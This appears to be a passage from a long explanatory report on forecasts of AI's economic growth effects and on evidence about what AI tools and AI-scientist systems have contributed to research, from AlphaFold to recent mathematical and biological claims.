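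The answer depends more on σ when AI does more of the work. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. If AI made all of it infinitely productive, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75. These figures are calculated as if displaced office workers stayed idle. GDP would rise further if they moved to the remaining tasks.

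Jones (2026) notes in his review *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. One reason he gives is that people still have to decide which matrix the computer should invert and which hypothesis to test. These decisions are the weak link in this example, and an AI that made them would remove it. Jones thinks growth could well rise above the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. The blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes his argument to mean that the gains will be small in the medium term.

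Jones and Tonetti also looked at how much past growth came from automating more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with all the later improvements in machines. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little, because the other tasks would have held output back. If the estimate is right, it strongly supports the idea that scope matters. But Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

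One forecast simulates a loop in which automation raises output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. A number called Φ (phi) measures the loop's strength. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating.

The simulation uses two sets of figures. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, Φ is 0.95. With the population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19% (0.95 × 1% / 0.05), but so slowly that it would still be only 2.5% in 2075. Average income in 2060 would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, Φ is about 2. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060, so the equations must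 have stopped describing a real economy by then. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to a low rate, because the economy can then grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

These results come from a March 2026 draft that Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary, and critics have cited different figures from other versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that followed a talk by Jones, cites 13% growth by 2040 as the fastest scenario. Its author expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier.

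Since 1950, people have chosen which tasks to automate and redesigned the work around each new machine, and no machine could do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's first set of figures is a reasonable guide if AI spreads as those machines did. But an AI that could do nearly every cognitive task, including planning, might remove many weak links within a few years. For AGI, the figures mainly show how much the last few tasks would matter, and many of those would be physical.

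### AI as additional workers

Other economists treat AI as a new supply of labour. The clearest comparison of this approach with AI as a tool is by Tobias Sytsma, of the research organisation RAND. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World" and an "Agent World". In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α · (A·L)^(1−α)

where K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and α is the share of output that goes to capital. AI appears only indirectly, by making each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive and so raising A faster. In Agent World, output is

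Y = K^α · (A·(L + ωN))^(1−α)

where N is the number of AI agents and ω (omega) is the number of human workers each one can replace, between 1 and 10. The agents also do research themselves. Firms can make more agents by buying more computing power, so the size of the human population no longer limits growth.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Growth averaged 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, where the median was 4.6%. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, when computing power was scarce or the agents were inefficient.

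Despite the two worlds' names, the difference of 3.8 percentage points between them mostly measures the value of wide scope, not the effect of keeping AI under human direction. Sytsma describes his agents as fully autonomous, but ωN depends only on how much work they do, not on who chooses their goals. An equally productive AI workforce would add just as much to output if people set its goals and could stop its work. Human approval would matter only if it slowed the agents down and so reduced ω.

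Sytsma also finds that growth takes off only when agents make up at least 90% of researchers, and that a share below 25% brings only marginal gains. A share of 90% matters because it means nine agents for every person. Human researchers don't hold the agents back in his equation for research, which adds the contributions of people and agents together.

A bigger problem is that Sytsma treats AI and human labour as perfect substitutes, so more of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. He acknowledges that growth in Agent World would probably be much lower if they were complements. He also assumes that agents are safe and that firms and workers adjust without friction, and he describes the results as an upper bound.

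With similar assumptions, some forecasts are much higher. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of estimates, reports that in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, growth reaches about 18% a year if AI automates all work within 20 years, while wages fall by about 85%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30% a year by the end of this century. It warns that this applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

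*GATE* (2025) is an economic model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. More computing power lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and the additional output pays for more computing power. Slow tasks can still limit total output, to a degree that the user sets with a single value of the parameter ρ. But once AI can do a task, it replaces people in that task completely. According to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the default scenario had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% in recent years.

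Growth in GATE is so fast partly because the model assumes a single planner who invests whatever amount is best for everyone. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts that amount at $25 trillion for 2025, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that some of the model's predictions are unrealistic, and that AI would often need robots or other equipment to replace people. The 23% is therefore a poor forecast for 2027. But GATE leaves out any effect of AI on research outside AI itself, such as work on new drugs or materials, so it shows that a model can produce explosive growth from AI doing ordinary work.

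Substitution and investment also matter when AI does only part of the work. A model published by Anthropic has three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. In little more than a year, that growth would match the entire gain that Jones and Tonetti, using their σ of 0.3, calculate from making cognitive work infinitely productive. The extreme scenario must therefore rely on easier substitution, more investment or displaced workers finding other productive jobs.

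Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's review of the growth models in this field, last updated in 2025, compares assumptions and gives no single growth figure. Jones and Tonetti list an earlier version among the works that point to explosive growth if AI automates both production and research. Trammell also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which finds that both this review and Jones's contain little about the possibility that AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, without improving as much at the wider range of work the economy needs.

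Most growth models also have AI take over a task as soon as it is the cheaper option, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow diffusion could delay this.

### Research or everything else

Amodei expects many of AI's benefits to come from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that its use in ordinary work will matter more. They start from US government estimates that research by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and double this to include public research. Output per worker grew by about 1.9% a year in the same period, so research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing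 knowledge.

They also argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The others require handling samples, using equipment or running long studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could also do most other jobs. Programming tools and laboratory machines have already automated parts of research without making science much faster, which is what one would expect from the weak-link argument.

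A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them would be worthwhile even if the first capable systems cost a lot to run. AI companies know the work well and have their own records to train on, and regulators seldom restrict it. Research can also tolerate many bad ideas if a few are excellent, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. In the terms used above, generating ideas has strong links as well as weak ones. But an excellent idea for a drug still has to be tested in the laboratory, so this last point applies better to software.

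The response adds that research on AI, chips and weapons could give a country more power than faster growth across the economy would, so governments might prioritize that research. A commenter objects separately that curing cancer would be worth much more to humanity than it would add to GDP. Epoch's argument and Amodei's forecast for medicine could therefore both be right, since a century of progress in biology might add little to measured output.

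By Epoch's figures, a 1% increase in all labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research. But the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a 1% increase in all labour takes about 20 times as many extra workers. Per worker, research would eventually add about four times as much to output (20/5). For growth, this favours research while capable AI is scarce and broad automation once it is plentiful. However, Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so a firm with a limited number of AI workers may still earn more by giving them ordinary jobs.

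## What AI has done for science as an instrument of analysis

Earlier tools automated parts of research without making science much faster. AlphaFold2 is a good test of whether AI is different, because it performs one well-defined step and became available suddenly. Google DeepMind released it in July 2021, so economists have had several years of results to study.

### The step AlphaFold took over

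A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Reading the chain from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape used to require an experiment. Typically, a laboratory makes and purifies the protein, grows it into a crystal, fires X-rays at it and works out the shape from the resulting pattern. This can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain, and by July 2022 its free database held more than 200 million predictions.

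*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a working paper without peer review, found that laboratories had not started doing fewer experiments, which they should have done if a prediction were as good as an experiment. The number of new experimental structures barely changed, and laboratories didn't move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

Structural biologists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, but AlphaFold's predictions also have limits. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug developer may need its shape with a drug attached.

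Laboratories instead used AlphaFold's predictions in their experiments. An X-ray pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, so researchers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, just under half of X-ray projects on proteins with no solved relative used this shortcut. The share then rose by 21 percentage points. AlphaFold made the calculation easier, but researchers still had to make the protein and grow the crystal.

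### What other researchers did with the predictions

Hill and Stein also looked at research that uses protein structures. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. After 2021, publications about the other proteins, excluding papers on structure, rose by 16 to 25% relative to publications about that 8%, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. AlphaFold probably explains the difference, because its predictions added little for proteins that already had an experimental structure but a great deal for the rest.

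Part of this increase may have come from researchers shifting their attention away from solved proteins. It also started from a low base, since the average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an unsolved one. Even after a 25% rise, an unsolved protein would have at most about a seventh as many.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation in zebrafish shows how an AI prediction can help scientists answer a question they have chosen. Her group knew that sperm and egg couldn't fuse without an egg protein called Bouncer, and wanted to find out how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the group to suspect that three sperm proteins worked together to make this recognition possible. The group then ran further experiments, which supported the idea.

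In drug research, Hill and Stein found no similar effect. An early step is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein involved in a disease. Published tests on the previously unsolved proteins didn't increase significantly, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their results private. Developers don't seem to have run out of possible targets, since a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suggest that developers first need to know what a protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals.

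Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tracked researchers as well as papers. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, calls the study independent but acknowledges Google DeepMind's support. Scientists who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than other structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold, a result that Google DeepMind (2025) repeats. But the researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold showed no significant increase in clinical citations.

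Productive laboratories may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold, which could explain why structures rose sharply among its users while Hill and Stein found a nearly flat total. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for such differences but say they can't rule them out.

### AI in 41 million papers

AlphaFold is an unusually powerful tool. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later accepted by *Nature*, gives a broader picture. It examines 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

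Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Checked against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and both missed papers and false alarms lower the score. It identified 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total. Common methods included neural networks for images and principal component analysis, a long-established statistical technique for simplifying data. The study is therefore mostly about analysis tools, and it misses any use of AI not apparent from the title and abstract.

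Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, while those who didn't use it took 8.70. Teams on AI papers were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists.

Some of the gap in output could appear even if AI had no effect. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published even one paper that used AI. Suppose every paper has a 1% chance of using AI. A scientist with 30 papers then has a 26% chance of counting as a user, while one with three papers has a 3% chance. If the comparison of output uses the same rule, the rule will make AI users look more productive. Well-funded groups may also be more likely to try AI and to publish a lot.

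The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. They conclude that AI itself contributes to it, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Two scientists with similar early records may still differ in funding, ambition or how fast their field moves.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson controlled for lasting differences between researchers and found that AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers. AlphaFold is only one tool in one area of science, but a threefold effect from mostly simpler tools would be surprising. Selection probably explains most of the threefold gap, although neither study shows exactly how much.

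### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Hao and colleagues also turned each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. A batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than a batch of other papers. The researchers found 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, and the researchers think this explains much of the narrowing.

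The 4.63% doesn't mean that science as a whole covers fewer topics, because the other 99.25% of papers still cover the rest. Science would narrow if AI drew researchers away from questions with little data. The career rewards make that plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure whether it is happening.

Two studies have looked for this kind of shift in research on proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold predicts with confidence. They estimate that for a protein whose whole structure is predicted with confidence, AlphaFold led to 41% more new experimental structures, and 64% more follow-up structures of proteins that laboratories had already studied. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and those that appeared tended to be closer to known proteins.

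Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. The share of structural research devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Mohnen and Gans would miss a change that affected all proteins equally. Sun and colleagues would notice it but might wrongly attribute it to AlphaFold, although papers that don't cite AlphaFold show no similar change. Sun and colleagues also count a protein as novel if no earlier structure came from its group of proteins with at least 70% similarity, so a protein with a moderately close relative can be novel by their measure but close to existing knowledge by Mohnen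 and Gans's. AlphaFold may have stopped a long decline in novelty without getting laboratories to study the most unfamiliar proteins.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Some AI programs help design the drug itself. In a 2024 article in *Drug Discovery Today*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many drug candidates discovered with AI had succeeded in trials by the end of 2023. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. In phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same as the historical rate. With only ten candidates, the true phase II rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

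If these results hold up in larger samples, they would suggest that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at finding the causes of disease. But companies may have chosen targets they already knew were fairly safe, which would raise the phase I success rate without any contribution from AI.

A later trial is more encouraging. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In 2025 it published a phase II trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. The trial was too small and short to show that the drug helps patients live longer, and one successful trial is weak evidence about AI-designed drugs in general.

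### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at a large US company, some of whom had received an AI tool that proposed new materials. It reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patent applications and 17% more product innovation.

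In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked that it be withdrawn from public circulation. It gave few details, citing student privacy. The paper therefore can't be used as evidence that such tools work, though MIT's statement doesn't show that they fail.

The paper had seemed especially useful for forecasting because it claimed to trace AI's effect from ideas to products. Any forecast that uses its 44% figure needs another source for that step. The forecasts by Acemoglu and by Jones and Tonetti rely on other evidence.

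### Can analysis make up for poor data?

AlphaFold's history partly supports the biologists' objection to Amodei, often shortened to "garbage in, garbage out". Laboratories have published about 130,000 unique protein structures since the 1970s, which would have cost about $13 billion at $100,000 each. AlphaFold's developers trained it on those available at the time, and its predictions could replace some new experiments only because laboratories had already done so many.

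But analysis also added to the data. AlphaFold was trained partly on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. Its later predictions helped laboratories interpret difficult X-ray patterns, apparently without lowering the quality of the results. Sun and colleagues found that structures linked to AlphaFold matched the experimental data less well on average, but those projects had started with poorer data, and the difference disappeared among structures with equally good data.

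Sometimes the missing data exist but nobody has published them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point out that published papers rarely describe failed experiments or the small adjustments that make a method work. They cite a 2016 study in which researchers had to collect records of failed attempts to make certain crystals before they could train a model on them. The model then predicted better conditions for making new crystals than experienced chemists did.

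Predictions might replace some patients in clinical trials. Mahajan describes a company, Unlearn.AI, that uses records from earlier trials to simulate a comparison group, for example in Alzheimer's disease. This is easier than simulating a new drug's effects, because the comparison group only has to show what happens without the drug. But enough people with the disease must still have taken part in earlier trials.

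The data-quality objection is therefore strongest where nobody has made the necessary measurements, and weaker where they exist but are scattered, unpublished or hard to interpret.

AlphaFold may also affect the data available to train later AI systems. Mohnen and Gans found that laboratories now produce more structures showing proteins in different shapes or attached to other molecules, but fewer from new protein families or with new kinds of fold. A laboratory that studies an unfamiliar protein gains little if the result helps train a future AI, so it has reason to leave such work to others.

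### From one step to the whole process

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model AI as a tool that helps scientists search through many possible combinations, rather than as full automation. AlphaFold fits this description well. Its effect on drug research has been modest so far, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Amodei could expect this too, since AI did only one step of the research and people did the others at their old pace.

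The record also can't show what an AI would choose to study, because scientists decided what to do with AlphaFold's predictions. An AI that directed many laboratories might assign some of them to unfamiliar proteins because the results would help the others. Or it might concentrate even more on areas with plenty of data, especially if its owner judged it by quick results.

AlphaFold helps identify the next bottleneck, which is finding out what proteins with newly predicted structures do and whether they matter in disease. An AI that ran this research couldn't make cells and animals grow faster, but it might greatly shorten the wait for a scientist to take an interest in a protein, find funding and choose an experiment. Hill and Stein's data don't separate these delays. Laboratory records that did would give a better idea of how much time an AI could save by running the research.

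## What happened when AI systems ran investigations themselves

AlphaFold did one step for scientists who had already chosen their question. Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems more of the work, from the first hypothesis to the analysis of the results. Most of these "AI scientists" are large language models inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model search the literature, run code, keep notes and divide work among copies of itself. Whether such a system ran an investigation or only did much of the labour depends on who chose the question, supplied the data, did the lab work and judged the result.

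### From a hypothesis to a laboratory result

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system in which AI agents propose and criticise hypotheses for a scientist's research goal, then rank them through a tournament of simulated debates. In the best-known test, José Penadés's group at Imperial College London asked the system why certain pieces of parasitic DNA turn up in many species of bacteria. After about ten years of work, the group had concluded, but not yet published, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria. Within two days the system had ranked the same explanation first.

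New Scientist later reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group that already described how this DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés agreed that the pieces had all been published separately. The system had therefore connected known facts, the kind of work Amodei thinks could yield hundreds of discoveries. But experts had already judged the question worth a decade of work, and they could recognise the right hypothesis because they knew the answer.

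Robin, a system that Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) built at FutureHouse, worked on a question whose answer nobody knew. The staff chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping the retina's support cells clear away debris, and suggested existing drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells. Robin analysed the measurements, then suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and more drugs to test. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

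The results did change the plan here, so Robin was acting as an agent. The project took about two and a half months, which was possible because tests on cells are quick. A trial to find out whether ripasudil saves anyone's sight would take years.

Scientists give Kosmos (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) a dataset and a broad objective. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Collaborators estimated that one run did six months of their own work. Independent scientists checked statements from its reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. If a conclusion depends on three such statements, and the errors are independent, all three are right only about half the time (0.794³). Accuracy was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 57.9% for statements that interpreted or combined results. Kosmos was therefore weakest at working out what results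 mean, which researchers need to do to decide what to do next.

The AI Scientist (Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs machine learning experiments entirely in code. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance before they withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so the standard was modest.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks went furthest in connecting a model to a laboratory. In a study from February 2026, they asked GPT-5 to cut the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell contents instead of living cells. The model designed a batch of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and the model used the measurements to design the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, the cost was 40% below the best published result. People still handled reagents and improved the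 protocols, and the study covered a single protein. The companies had also chosen cost as the measure of progress, so the model didn't have to choose one.

### The enzyme dispute

In February 2026, Anthropic expected agents in science to take over slow analysis so that people could make the discoveries, according to Fortune (2026). In September the company went further, writing that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

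Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. They gave it five known examples. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. One agent found a row of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The row sits beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein, a layout that resembles CRISPR. People did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

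Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives his account. He first found the enzymes in 2022. His group later identified the neighbouring RNA genes by analysing a public dataset that Anthropic's agents also used. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that many people in the field knew about the work.

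Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists couldn't read them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged others had already identified the enzyme, and that the company claimed only to have found the pattern of repeats beside it.

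The overlap doesn't show that Claude copied anything, since Mestre says that people in the field do much the same things. Part of the answer may also have been public, because a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 that covers the enzymes he found, and applications normally become public after 18 months. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing its prompts and the agents' full logs. A cleaner test would be to hide several invented arrays in a DNA database and count how many the agents find, because nobody could have told the model about them.

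Even by Anthropic's account, the company's biologists decided to search for reverse transcriptases. The agents picked which of 200,000 genes deserved attention, a task that takes an expert weeks or months. They therefore had some control over the search, but only within a question that people had set.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025 OpenAI researchers mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. By the spring of 2026 models were producing new mathematics. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how Claude took a few hours and about thirty attempts to solve a problem that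 had occupied the computer scientist Donald Knuth for several weeks. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In August OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. As with the enzymes, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the result came from people who were already close to it.

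On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If the manuscripts answer 372 of the problems posed, the model produced a publishable answer to about one in eleven. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would show what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

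Many of the results remain unchecked. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If each group has one main result, about 156 had such a proof and about 216 depended on human readers to check them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

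Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of a low error rate, because most of the manuscripts have probably had few readers. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. Reading them is slow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

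It is also unclear who chose all the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked about this, and it hasn't published the prompts.

The division of labour is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. He chose the problem and the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge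 replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet expert in the parts it worked out.

### Who did what

| Investigation | Chose the question | Supplied the data | Did the bench work | Judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist, parasitic DNA | Penadés's group | Published papers, including the group's own | The group, beforehand | The group, which knew the answer |
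| Robin, macular degeneration | FutureHouse staff | Published papers and the staff's experiments | FutureHouse staff | Robin analysed the data, and people set the criteria |
| Kosmos | Scientists who used it | The same scientists | Nobody during the run | Independent scientists |
| The AI Scientist | Developers set the field, and the system chose ideas | Its own experiments in code | None needed | Workshop reviewers |
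| GPT-5, protein production | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Robots | Robots, with help from staff | Measured cost |
| Claude, enzymes | Anthropic's biologists, while agents chose the leads | DNA databases | Anthropic's biologists | Unsettled, with no peer review yet |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, and perhaps sometimes the model | None needed | None needed | Lean for about 42% of main results, readers for the rest |
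| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | None needed | None needed | Groups of Lean specialists |

The AI's scope varies widely among these cases, but people still chose the question in nearly all of them. The AI often chose the next step within the investigation. For example, Robin proposed a follow-up experiment, and GPT-5 designed five batches using earlier results. In the laboratory cases, no AI decided that its owners were working on the wrong disease or measuring the wrong thing.

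### Co-scientists or discoverers?

Bisht and colleagues argued in May 2026 that more computing power and better scaffolds won't change this division of labour. They accept that AI systems are useful "co-scientists" but say that developers haven't built them for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. Their example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in a lithium battery.

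One of their four challenges is choosing the problem. In what they call the McNamara fallacy, institutions measure what is easy to measure and come to treat the rest as unimportant. An AI can search for materials that conduct ions well, but with current systems, people have to decide whether poor conductivity is what limits batteries. The real obstacle might be the contact between electrolyte and electrode, or the difficulty of manufacturing the material.

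Published papers also leave out failures and practical know-how, so a model trained on them may not learn when to give up on an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li, in which language models could extend known results in simulated research but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was supposed to be impossible. His colleagues were hostile for years, but he later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the literature of that time would probably have dismissed the pattern too.

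They also worry that training on human preferences narrows the range of ideas a model suggests, because the people who rate its answers tend to reward familiar ideas. In battery research, models may keep suggesting the same few well-studied families of materials.

Their remaining challenge concerns testing. Many scientific benchmarks reward a single correct prediction instead of an investigation that changes course. Some don't even measure the intended skill: models have achieved top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing the X-rays. AI systems also make far more predictions than laboratories have tested. Google DeepMind's GNoME program predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which laboratories had independently made 736 by publication. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but a later review found that the overwhelming majority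 of the structures it evaluated were not new, not practical to make or not useful.

Some of these obstacles may last longer than others. A laboratory that lets an AI design thousands of experiments also records thousands of failures, so GPT-5's work with Ginkgo produced the data that published papers omit. That work also weakens the claim by Bisht and colleagues that current systems cannot feed physical results back into the models that made the predictions, although GPT-5 was adjusting recipes and not revising a theory. The choice of problem looks harder to fix this way, because no machine can quickly score whether a question was worth asking.

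A separate problem is that their definition of a co-scientist, though accurate for today's systems, could still apply after an AI had taken over directing the research. A system counts as a co-scientist if people still do at least one of four things: specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the experiments or interpret the results. Amodei's virtual biologist could choose every question and every experiment and still be a co-scientist because graduate students did the lab work.

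### Twelve models with similar ideas

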